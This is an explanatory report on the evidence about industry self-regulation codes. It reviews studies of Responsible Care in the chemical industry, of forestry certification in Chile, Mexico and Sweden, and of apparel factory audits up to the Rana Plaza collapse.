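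In their example, local regulators or politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, so one in Louisiana may come under the code for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers first estimated how strongly such outside pressures predicted membership. They then tested whether plants whose owners had been pushed towards the programme polluted more or less than similar plants whose owners had not.

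For a company with several plants, the pressures included the regulations its other plants faced, how polluting those plants' lines of business were, and the neighbourhoods they were in. To include companies with a single plant, the researchers also used whether the company had belonged to the association before the programme existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership made a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9 percent higher than at an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the scale of the plant, was 15.1 percent higher. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so membership set a plant's progress back by roughly four years.

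These figures are reliable only if the outside pressures affected a plant's pollution solely through membership. That would not be the case if, for example, Dow developed a cleaner process for New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana. Firms that joined a trade association in the 1980s may also have differed from others in ways that influenced their later pollution. Statistical tests cannot prove that an instrument is valid, though they can detect some that are not.

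An earlier draft of the paper, which covered 2,735 plants, found no clear average difference between members and equivalent non-members. In that draft, members looked much worse in a simple comparison than after the correction for selection, which suggests that firms with persistent pollution problems were more likely to join. The 15.9 percent figure is therefore less certain than the finding that members' plants became no cleaner than others, which holds in both versions and in the earlier study by King and Lenox.

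If membership did increase pollution, the most likely reason is moral hazard, since firms may have become less careful once they could point to the programme. Some evidence suggests that regulators treated members more gently. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that federal workplace safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members and may have been more lenient during them. Planned visits are the best sign of an inspector's general attitude because a plant's current conduct does not trigger them. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall. The study covered safety inspectors, so we do not know whether environmental inspectors did the same.

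### Did members have fewer accidents?

After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a US national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether the programme prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did so in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* by combining pollution records with government reports of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. There were 304 such accidents at 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001.

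Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members tended to run larger plants in more polluting lines of business, so estimating the effect of membership again required an instrumental variable.

To estimate how membership affected accidents, the study used the share of a firm's emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, for which the law required strict controls. A firm with a high share had to install those controls anyway, so it could join Responsible Care, promise to reduce pollution, and get good publicity at little extra cost. A device that cleans exhaust gases should not affect whether a reactor overheats or a worker falls from a ladder, so the share should influence accidents only through membership.

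| Estimated accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Accidents linked to the codes or to process safety | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

These are large effects. The researchers put the savings in property damage alone at between 180 and 800 million dollars a year.

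The size of the effect is open to doubt. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. The model also implies that members would have had 4.31 serious accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members. At least one of the estimates must be badly wrong, because the model puts accidents linked to the codes or to process safety at 6.70 without the programme, even though these are a subset of the serious accidents it puts at 4.31.

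The researchers also tried a simpler method, which matched each member plant with a non-member plant that had similar recorded characteristics. This method gave an estimated benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, but it doesn't depend on the instrument.

The instrument may be unreliable. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, applied a very similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents over the whole period. In their data, firms with a higher share of hazardous pollutants were, if anything, less likely to join. They had expected this in their 2014 draft, reasoning that firms already paying for compulsory controls would not want the extra cost of a voluntary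 programme. It is hard to place much weight on the results when two teams can give opposite and equally plausible explanations of how the instrument affects joining.

Both findings could be right for the periods they cover. Li and colleagues suggest that the programme may have prevented accidents in its early years, when the memory of Bhopal was fresh, and that the rest of the industry later caught up.

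### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

If the early reduction in accidents was real, why would members have kept their promise to reduce accidents but not their promise to reduce pollution, when both were part of the same programme and neither carried penalties?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain this difference by firms' incentives to keep each promise. A firm that prevents an explosion avoids damage to its own plant and reduces its liability and insurance costs. Many safety improvements require attention more than money, and workers have an obvious interest in carrying them out. Reducing toxic emissions, however, usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. The law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a firm might gain nothing by reducing its emissions of them.

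If this is correct, the programme worked mainly as a reminder. Chief executives had to sign a yearly report, answer to other chief executives at regional meetings, and have their plants audit themselves. These requirements could get a manager to fix a neglected safety problem that was already costing the company money, but they would not get the manager to buy a scrubber that would never pay for itself.

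Outsiders can also see an accident and tell which plant had it, whereas they learn about routine emissions only if they look up the figures. A firm worried about its reputation therefore has more reason to prevent an explosion than to reduce a steady release of solvent.

This explanation also fits the fading of the effect. If safety measures pay for themselves, firms outside the association have a reason to adopt them too once they notice. The code would then have sped up improvements that most firms would have made eventually, which is still valuable when delay means more deaths.

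### What outside audits added

In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review in which people from other chemical companies checked whether a member had the required management systems. The reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. In 2002 the association announced a more thorough reform with compulsory third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King recalls that, after some initial resistance, the industry responded constructively to his study with Lenox by changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a system for disciplining and helping firms that fell short.

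*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) gives another reason for the association to act: companies had begun to distance themselves from Responsible Care, because a firm that had adopted all the practices had nothing further to achieve.

Certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it had a system for setting environmental and safety goals, measuring progress and correcting failures. The standard did not limit how much a plant could emit, so a company could set modest goals and still pass if it documented its system well.

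There was some reason to expect the audits to bring an improvement, because the association modelled them on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others. But companies chose whether to seek ISO certification, whereas every member of the association had to pass the Responsible Care audit, including those that saw no use in it.

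The reform let researchers compare members with non-members before and after certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, did this for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and the result held under several assumptions about why firms join.

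In their 2013 draft, members' and non-members' emissions did not decline at significantly different rates after certification. The draft had seemed more promising because members' emissions fell by about 31,000 pounds per plant more than non-members' did, but members had started with more than twice the emissions, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds.

The results for accidents were similar. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

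The audits may have had an effect even though the result is not significant. Serious accidents are so rare (150 in 16 years across 1,460 plants in the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues) that only a large change would be detectable. Firms may also have started to prepare when the association announced the audits in 2002, which would blur the comparison between the years before and after 2005. The association also refused repeated requests for a full list of members for 2002 to 2004, so the researchers had to assume that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout.

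Still, the simplest explanation is that the auditors checked management systems, while the researchers measured emissions and accidents. An audit can establish that a company has procedures and follows them, but whether those procedures reduce pollution depends on the goals the company sets. In the Tuck article, King was optimistic about the reform, partly because his later research suggested that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The later studies of emissions and accidents do not support his optimism.

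### Canada, and the years since 2010

Responsible Care began in Canada, where the chemical producers' association wrote a one-page policy statement in 1979 and made it a condition of membership in 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster. The Canadian programme was stricter than the American one in its early years. From 1993, members had to publish their emissions. External verification began in 1994, eleven years before it became compulsory in the United States, and some verification teams included local residents. The association also asked one company to leave for not doing the required public outreach.

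Moffet and colleagues report that members of the Canadian association cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. They do not attribute the whole reduction to the code. In the same years, the government required companies to report their pollution, ran its own voluntary programme to reduce toxic releases and set legal limits on some substances. Interviewees from inside and outside the companies agreed that Responsible Care had helped spread the cuts across all members instead of a few leaders. This is plausible, but the study did not compare members with other firms. That would have been difficult because members accounted for more than 90 percent of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity.

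External verification did not guarantee that members obeyed the law. Canadian authorities prosecuted several members for environmental offences in the 1990s. In 1995, one member, Tioxide, received what was then the largest penalty under federal environmental law. Members that broke the law did not automatically lose their certificates. The association argued that minor breaches did not justify expulsion and that it would lose its influence over any company it expelled.

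By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of the programme. Many of their industry associations did not require members to take part, and many programmes in developing countries had no audits, so the American and Canadian results may not apply in those countries.

The American comparisons between members and non-members end in 2010, and the more recent figures come from the association itself. In 2024 the American Chemistry Council reported that members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 percent and nitrogen oxide emissions by 19 percent, and that their employee injury rate was the lowest in the programme's history. The improvements may be real, but the figures do not include firms outside the programme.

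### The conditions behind these results

Firms joined the association partly for its lobbying and public relations, and membership required them to accept the Responsible Care codes. Some members therefore had no particular interest in the programme, which may explain why so many laggards belonged. A code that firms could sign separately might attract more committed firms, but it would also be easier to leave.

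The law also came to require most of what the programme did. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13 percent of the activities in the original codes in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. In 1992, for example, the federal government introduced a standard for preventing major chemical accidents, which applied to members and non-members alike. By the time the outside audits began, a non-member that obeyed the law was already doing most of what members had promised, so there was little left for certification to change. This overlap cannot explain the earlier results on pollution, because members made no extra progress even in the programme's first years, when the codes went furthest beyond the law.

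Finally, outsiders could measure the results without the association's help. The researchers took emissions data from a public inventory and accident data from government records, and both sources covered members and non-members in the same way. King and Lenox noted that chemical manufacturing was one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

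## What did forestry codes change in the forests?

Forestry allows a test that the chemical industry did not, because rival codes cover the same kind of land. Environmental groups founded one of the leading codes, while timber companies and their associations created several others. Satellites record where trees disappear, so researchers can check results without relying on the companies. In Chile, three schemes together slowed the replacement of natural forest with plantations by 2 to 23 percent on the land they covered, and the industry-written scheme did worst. In Mexico and Sweden, researchers detected no benefit to forests from certification.

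### Two kinds of forestry code

Environmental groups set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 because governments had failed to act together against deforestation, according to *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025). Its members vote in three chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests, so timber companies cannot rewrite the rules on their own. To get FSC certification, a forest owner must pass an audit by an independent certifier. A certificate lasts five years, but the certifier inspects the forest every year, and an owner that is slow to correct a fault can lose the certificate (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, 2015).

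According to Nash, the largest American forest companies commissioned opinion polls in the late 1980s and early 1990s and learned that about 55 percent of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. In 1990 the US government also listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest. The American Forest & Paper Association, whose members owned about 90 percent of the country's industrial timberland, adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. Its main purpose, according to the association's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), was to improve the health and growth of private forests, and a secondary purpose was to "improve the public policy climate" for forestry. Members had to replant promptly, protect streams and limit the size of clear-cuts. For wildlife, they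 were mainly expected to adopt company policies and support research.

In 1999 European forestry associations founded a more flexible alternative to FSC, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). It endorses national schemes that meet its benchmark, and many of its voting members are close to the industry.

### How SFI changed under pressure

The association lost members because of SFI, which became a condition of membership in 1996. That year it expelled 15 companies, and another 10 resigned, citing SFI as a reason. This was a substantial loss for a body with some 200 members. By contrast, the chemical association expelled nobody in the first decade of Responsible Care. The forestry association gave no reasons for the expulsions in its summary, so the 15 companies may have been expelled for declining to take part rather than for logging badly.

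The association's strictness about membership did not satisfy its critics. In November 1996, BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* reported that the association was being criticized because SFI had no independent certification. Two years later the association introduced voluntary verification, which a company could carry out itself or leave to a customer or an independent firm. Some buyers still wanted more. In BuildingGreen's *Sustainable Forest Industry* (2000), the editors said their directory of green building products accepted only FSC-certified wood.

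Outside audits then spread quickly. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program* (Sampson) reports that independent auditors certified about 283,000 hectares in the first year, and that the programme expected them to cover more than 34 million of its 45.7 million hectares by the end of 2002. From 2002, lead auditors needed a recognised professional qualification. Companies that passed an outside audit had to publish a summary of the findings. Anyone who saw a questionable practice in a forest could file a complaint, which could lead to the company losing its certificate.

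The association also gave up control of the rules. Sampson explains that market research had shown the programme was less credible because the association ran it. In 2001 the association handed the standard to a 15-member board, split equally among environmental organisations, academic or professional experts, and industry leaders. The board became legally independent in January 2002. One of its first acts was to require members to plan how to protect known sites with critically imperilled species.

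These changes brought SFI closer to FSC, which already had independent audits and shared control between business and environmental groups. We would expect this if SFI was competing for buyers who doubted an industry scheme. The evidence for such competition is mostly the timing and the market research, since Sampson, who writes favourably of SFI, does not mention FSC. The two codes' American standards still differ on subjects including clear-cutting, chemicals and plantations, according to the Fibre Box Association's *Sustainable Forestry and Certification Programs in the United States* (2023).

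It is much harder to tell what SFI changed in the forests. The association's own figures show that trained loggers delivered 34 percent of members' wood in 1995 and 80 percent in 1997. Replanting did not show a similar change. Of the land that members planted or seeded, they finished 97 percent within two years of the final harvest in both 1995 and 1998. Members were evidently already doing most of what this rule required when the programme began.

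Blackman and colleagues cite two American studies from 2005 with more favourable results. One found that loggers followed recommended practices more often when they delivered to a mill with SFI certification. The other found that landowners certified by SFI or FSC did more for biodiversity than uncertified ones. Neither study corrected for selection effects.

A company could also formally comply with a code and still behave badly. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coming to a Store Near You*, environmentalists pointed out that Pacific Lumber was formally complying with SFI when California suspended its forestry licence after hundreds of violations of state rules.

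### Three schemes in Chile

Chile provides the best comparison of an industry code with its rivals. Timber companies there had long cleared natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus. In *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) found that owners turned 38 percent of the natural forest on the studied properties into plantations between 1986 and 2011. A law to protect native forest spent 15 years in parliament before it passed in 2007.

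American retailers had meanwhile begun asking for more sustainable wood. In response, Chile's main forestry association and several semi-public agencies wrote a national code called CERTFOR. The two largest companies, Arauco and CMPC, sought CERTFOR certificates for most of their subsidiaries, while some other companies chose FSC.

The campaign group ForestEthics did not trust the industry's code. In 2002 it placed advertisements in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy Chilean wood only if it was certified by FSC. The retailer Home Depot then helped bring Arauco and CMPC together with environmental groups, and in 2003 they all signed an agreement called the Joint Solutions Project. The companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their land.

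Heilmayr and Lambin matched the properties in each scheme with similar timber-company properties that were in no scheme. They compared how the yearly rate of conversion to plantations changed in the two groups from 1986–2001 to 2001–2011.

| Scheme | Who wrote the rules | Estimated effect on the share of natural forest converted each year |
|---|---|---|
| FSC only | Business, environmental and social members | −0.87 percentage points (±0.37) |
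| Joint Solutions Project only | Companies and environmental groups, after a campaign | −0.51 percentage points (±0.30) |
| CERTFOR only | The industry association and semi-public agencies | No significant change |

For all participating properties, the estimated reduction was 0.34 percentage points, and the range of 2 to 23 percent reflects the uncertainty around that figure. The combined result was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for similarities between properties of the same company, but the separate results for FSC and the Joint Solutions Project remained significant.

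The researchers estimate that the three schemes together preserved only 3,820 hectares of forest, while owners converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. All three schemes were supposed to end conversion completely, so many participants seem to have broken their promise. Part of the shortfall arises because the second period begins in 2001 and includes clearing from before the companies had promised anything. The schemes did not appear to push the clearing onto neighbouring land.

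All three schemes banned conversion in similar terms and called for third-party monitoring, so the wording of the ban cannot easily explain why CERTFOR did worst. FSC was stricter about past conversion and restricted the certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest. It also attracted companies that had cleared less to begin with and were willing to work with environmental groups. Because of these differences, and because there were only three schemes to compare, Heilmayr and Lambin do not claim that cooperation with environmental groups caused the better results.

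Competition from FSC may still have improved the industry's code, CERTFOR. Early outside reviews found that CERTFOR protected natural forests weakly. The final version clearly limited their conversion, and Heilmayr and Lambin think FSC's existence may have been the reason. Campaigners continued to criticise CERTFOR, and Arauco and CMPC eventually also sought FSC certification. So buyers and campaigners probably influenced both what the industry's code required and which code the companies chose.

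### No detectable effect in Mexico and Sweden

FSC certification succeeded in Chile, but *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico. The paper's 2015 draft compared 64 forests that had held a certificate, almost all communally owned, with about 140 similar uncertified forests in the same regions. It used satellite images to measure how much of each forest was lost each year from 2001 to 2012.

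On average, the forests in this comparison lost about 0.11 percent of their area a year. The draft estimates that certification raised the loss by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of roughly a quarter to a considerable increase. The study could therefore have missed a benefit as large as the combined one in Chile. The researchers also found no effects in particular regions, in forests where loggers cut only selected trees, or in the two years before certification, when owners might have been preparing for the audit.

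Swedish law requires owners to replant the land they log, so researchers studied how owners treated that land. All the large forestry companies in Sweden hold FSC certificates, so the researchers had no similar uncertified companies for comparison and studied small private owners instead. Dröge and colleagues include this 2018 evaluation among those that found no benefit.

Inspectors from the Swedish Forest Agency visit a random sample of plots before felling and about a year afterwards. They measure the sensitive habitats, protective strips of forest and unusual trees that owners are supposed to leave intact. The researchers telephoned the owners to ask whether they had been certified when they felled, and compared 247 certified plots with 516 uncertified ones.

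Certified owners had damaged these areas on 62 percent of their plots, and uncertified owners on 66 percent. After the researchers adjusted for location, year and the characteristics of plots and owners, the certified group did 1 percentage point worse, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The certification rules also require owners to leave at least 10 living trees per hectare. In a second sample, certified owners left 9.4 and uncertified owners 7.9, but this difference also disappeared after similar adjustments.

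Swedish forestry law already required every owner to protect the areas that inspectors measured, and the two certification schemes added little to that requirement. Most owners in both groups still failed to protect these areas fully. Certification could have helped by making owners obey the law, but the auditors evidently did not achieve this.

### Why auditors can demand many changes with little measured effect

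Studies of what auditors ask for are often more encouraging. When an auditor finds a fault in a forest, the owner receives a corrective action request, which states what must change before the certifier will grant or renew a certificate. Blackman and colleagues review several studies of these requests. Newsom and Hewitt examined the requests to 129 forests in 21 countries and found that most called for substantial changes on the ground. Peña-Claros and colleagues studied 123 forests in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that auditors raised a given problem less often at renewal than at the first audit.

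Moore and colleagues (2012) surveyed certified forest managers in the United States and Canada by email and concluded that FSC and SFI had both prompted substantial changes in how the managers ran their forests. Managers know what they changed, but because they paid for certification, they also have a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

Such findings can coexist with little measured effect partly because many requests are minor. An earlier analysis by Blackman and other researchers covered more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican forests. Most were about minor procedures, and they concerned social, economic and legal issues more than environmental changes on the ground. In Bolivia, Nebel and colleagues found mostly small faults that were easy to correct, probably because the owners who sought certification were already among the best.

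Even a major request shows only what a certified owner had to do, and uncertified owners may have made the same change without an auditor.

Some improvements also fall outside what researchers measure. FSC's rules cover workers' conditions and the rights of Indigenous peoples, which satellite images don't show. In Gabon, certified forests had narrower logging roads and seemed to suffer less damage to the trees left standing, according to a study that Dröge and colleagues cite. Measuring only forest loss could easily miss these differences. The evaluations in Mexico and Sweden give buyers little reason to assume that a label has saved any trees, but they don't rule out other benefits.

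### Who wrote the rules and who bought the wood

The results from Chile suggest that a code works better when the industry does not control it. But in Sweden, the researchers found no difference between PEFC, which forest owners' associations had started, and FSC, whose national rules environmental groups had helped to write. The Swedish versions of the two codes required much the same things. Outside control probably matters mainly for what it adds, such as stricter rules or critics who keep watching after companies have signed.

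In Chile, buyers and campaigners pressured companies that had a lot to change. Before the schemes began, the participating properties were losing natural forest at 1.83 percent a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile as a whole. In Mexico, the early promoters of FSC concentrated on forests that were already well run, so certification had less to improve.

The kind of pressure also differed. Forest owners in northern Mexico wanted certificates so they could sell to Europe, while government subsidies mattered more in the south. Blackman and colleagues found no detectable effect in either area. Swedish owners could earn up to about 5 percent more for certified wood. A higher price or a new market rewards every owner who qualifies, including those who don't need to change anything. Home Depot and the campaigners instead wanted specific companies to stop a specific practice, and those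 companies risked losing American customers if they refused.

### What outsiders can see

*Not seeing the forest for the trees?* (2009) points out that evaluators long judged certification by how strict the rules were, who took part and how much land it covered. Researchers can now use satellite data to study the forests themselves, and the results since 2018 are mixed. In the Brazilian Amazon, Rana and Sills (2024) found that FSC certification made deforestation less likely. Studies in Peru and Cameroon each found a very small reduction in deforestation in only one of the regions examined, and another study in the Peruvian Amazon found no reduction.

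In the broadest test, Dröge and colleagues used satellite data from more than 113 countries for 2005 to 2019 to test whether countries lost less forest as FSC and PEFC certified more of it. After allowing for factors such as income, population and corruption, they found no significant link for either scheme, although they had expected FSC to do better.

National averages can miss such an effect. In 2019 FSC covered about 5 percent of the world's forest and PEFC about 8 percent, and most certified forest is in Europe and North America, far from the worst tropical deforestation. Much of the loss comes from farmers who clear land for cattle, soy or palm oil and don't need a timber certificate. Certification could therefore protect the forests it covers without changing a country's total.

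The source of the data may also affect whether a study finds a benefit from FSC. Dröge and colleagues describe two other international studies that found one, and both used forest statistics that governments reported themselves. Like theirs, an earlier study using satellite data found no benefit. The studies also covered different years and countries, so self-reporting may not fully explain the different results.

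Outsiders often cannot tell which forests belong to a scheme, even with satellites. Dröge and colleagues had to use national totals because detailed maps of certified land are not publicly available. In Mexico, Blackman and his co-authors had to leave out 37 of the 101 forests that had ever held an FSC certificate, because they could not match them to property and permit records or did not know when the certificates had been valid. The Swedish researchers had excellent inspection data but needed a telephone survey to learn who was certified, and fewer than half of the owners gave them an answer.

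## What did apparel codes change in the factories?

Clothing brands rarely own the factories that sew their products, so a brand that adopts a code is asking other companies to change. Brands and their associations have sent auditors into factories tens of thousands of times since the 1990s to check whether those companies do. In the 2010s, the average working week in audited factories became shorter and auditors found almost no child labour, but pay stayed close to the legal minimum and workers gained little freedom to form unions. The clearest success was in Bangladesh, where brands agreed on detailed rules for making factory buildings safer after a disaster in 2013.

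### Who writes the codes and who pays the auditors

Nike, Gap and other brands began writing codes for their suppliers after campaigners exposed sweatshops and child labour. A typical code limits working hours, bans child and forced labour, and requires safe premises, lawful pay and respect for the right to form a union.

Trade associations wrote some of the shared apparel codes. In the United States, the apparel manufacturers' association set up Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), which certifies individual factories. Many European retailers and importers use the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), which the trade association amfori now runs. Other codes are agreements between brands and unions. Most of the statistical evidence concerns codes that a single brand wrote, but it is still relevant to WRAP and BSCI because they rely on the same kind of audit.

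A brand places an order with a supplier and asks it to follow the code. An auditor, usually from a commercial inspection company, then spends a day or two at the factory inspecting the premises, reading the payroll and interviewing workers. In countries from Vietnam to Honduras, private auditors are more likely than government inspectors to visit factories, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*. The supplier's main incentive to comply is the threat that the brand could take its orders elsewhere if the auditor finds many violations, as Riles (2021) explains in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*.

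Buyers' threat to enforce the codes is often weak. They enforce price, volume and delivery date by contract but tend to treat the code as separate from the contract, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. "There is no greater power than a purchase order," one person told the centre. Audits also generally leave out subcontractors, so a supplier can pass even if part of its work is done in a factory that no auditor visits.

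Either the brand buying the clothes or its supplier may pay the auditor, and who pays seems to affect what the auditor reports. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring global supply chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Auditors also recorded fewer when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male, and when a team member had audited the factory before.

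Some of these differences could come from the factories themselves. A well-run factory may be more willing to pay for its own audit, and a factory that an auditor has visited before may have corrected its faults. But it is harder to see why factories that happen to get better-trained auditors would have worse conditions. More likely, some auditors overlook violations or choose not to report them. Experiments in other industries also suggest that pay affects what auditors report.

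### What Nike's audit records showed

Nike gave Locke, Qin and Brause access to its audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. In *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (2007), they concluded that monitoring alone had produced only limited results, even though Nike had spent heavily on it. Conditions seemed to improve much more where suppliers also got help with scheduling their work and raising quality and efficiency.

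Locke later extended the research to other companies, including the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. His evidence came from more than 120 factories and 700 interviews in 14 countries. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power*, Locke (2013) reports that conditions improved somewhat at some suppliers but stagnated or worsened at many others. Improvements were more common in health and safety than in working hours or the freedom to organise. Many factories also moved in and out of compliance, so a good result one year did not reliably predict a good result the next.

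Nike's training in lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delays, had almost the opposite pattern of results. In *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke compared changes at more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Violations of standards mainly on wages and working hours fell by 15 percentage points at factories that adopted the method, relative to the others. The researchers found no effect on health and safety.

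A manager can unlock a fire exit the same day an auditor asks, but a factory that regularly falls behind on orders cannot easily stop overtime just because a code forbids it. Lean production may have made shorter hours feasible. The factories that adopted it may also have had more capable managers to begin with, though the comparison accounts for differences between factories that don't change over time.

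### What 40,000 audits found

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, obtained about 40,000 audits from a global auditing company. The audits covered seven years, more than 12 countries and 13 industries, including clothing, footwear and toys. Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson summarise the results in a chapter of *Decent work in a globalized economy* (Delautre, Echeverría Manrique and Fenwick, 2021).

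| Average across countries and industries | Around 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly working hours | 60 | 55 |
| Days worked in a row without a rest day | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Share of workers with correct pay under local law | 90% | 94% |
| Labour violations per audit | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Health and safety violations per audit | 2.5 | 5, after a peak above 6 |

Auditors also found almost no child labour. They recorded little forced labour or discrimination, but these are hard to detect in a short visit. A woman whose supervisor harasses her is unlikely to tell a stranger about it at the factory.

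Many companies paid more attention to safety after the Bangladesh disaster, so recorded violations may have increased because auditors found faults they would previously have missed, not because conditions worsened. Hours may have fallen because governments enforced their own labour laws better, and the figures include no factories without a code to help isolate the codes' effect. The mix of factories also changed from year to year as brands gained and dropped suppliers.

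To avoid this last problem, Kuruvilla followed a group of factories that auditors had visited repeatedly between 2014 and 2018, some of them more than ten times. He found no sustained improvement in wages, the share of workers paid correctly, or weekly hours. This is the most direct evidence against the view that repeated audits gradually improve a factory.

The audits are often unreliable. In more than half of cases in China and India, the auditing company doubted the factory's information or saw clear signs that the factory had falsified it. The figure for the toy industry was 61 percent. In Guangdong, China, consultants charge factories to get them through audits. Kuruvilla and Li studied 15 of these consulting firms and the work logs that one consultant had kept for eight years. The consultants coached workers on what to say and supplied software that generates false payrolls. They also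 rented better-looking factories for the day of the audit and chose someone presentable to impersonate the manager.

### Why carrying out a code may not help workers

Kuruvilla and his co-authors accept that many brands, especially smaller ones out of the public eye, adopt codes for show, as critics have long suspected. Nike, Gap and Adidas, however, have run large, well-funded programmes for two decades. Such companies put their policies into practice, but those practices do not reliably produce the intended outcomes.

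In *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (2020), Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because nobody can see clearly what works. Falsified records hide what suppliers do, and brands judge the same conduct differently. Kuruvilla found that two of the roughly 70 brands served by one supplier had audited the same factory at about the same time. One rated it "acceptable" and the other found "major deficiencies". Conflicting results like these make it hard for a manager to know what to fix.

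Factors that improve compliance in one place may also fail to do so in another. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* examined 30 Chinese factories that supplied one retailer. Factories that sold the retailer a larger share of their output, or had supplied it for longer, complied no better with its code. Their ownership and location mattered more. Thirty factories are too few to rule out a modest effect of the retailer's bargaining power.

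The theory probably explains only part of the failure, because brands don't always act on what their auditors find. In 2020, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin compared one global company's purchases with its compliance records and found no relationship. Factories with mediocre records were getting more orders, while improving factories were getting fewer. The company had the information it needed to reward better conditions, so better auditing would not have solved this problem.

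Buyers can also make it harder for factories to comply. In a global survey of 1,454 suppliers by the International Labour Organization (ILO), low prices, short deadlines and inaccurate specifications were associated with lower wages and longer hours. One department of a brand may therefore ask a factory to limit overtime while another places an order that the factory can't finish without it.

Kuruvilla also describes a large retailer whose suppliers did improve. It gave them five years to reach a required level of compliance and guaranteed to keep buying from them until then. This gave suppliers a reason to invest, since they were sure of orders while they improved and might lose them afterwards if they failed. This was only one company, but its suppliers had very different incentives from those in the study by Amengual and colleagues.

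### What auditors checked at Rana Plaza

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people and injuring more than 2,000. It housed five garment factories, and commercial auditors had inspected at least two of them.

The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of these, Phantom Apparel, a few months earlier for a BSCI member. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that after the collapse, TÜV Rheinland said it had used BSCI's tools and procedures, and that this system did not cover fire and building safety. An auditor could therefore have followed the code's procedures exactly without checking whether the building was safe.

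The audit report nevertheless described the building's construction quality as good, according to *More for show than safety* by ECCHR, a human rights organisation based in Berlin. ECCHR asks why the report commented on construction at all if checking the structure was not part of the job. A buyer who read that comment could reasonably have thought that someone had checked the structure.

ECCHR also says the auditors failed to note child labour, discrimination against women, forced overtime and the absence of trade unions, all of which a social audit is meant to cover. ECCHR was involved in a complaint against the company, so these are one side's allegations. If they are correct, a broader checklist would not have been enough, because the auditors missed abuses already on it.

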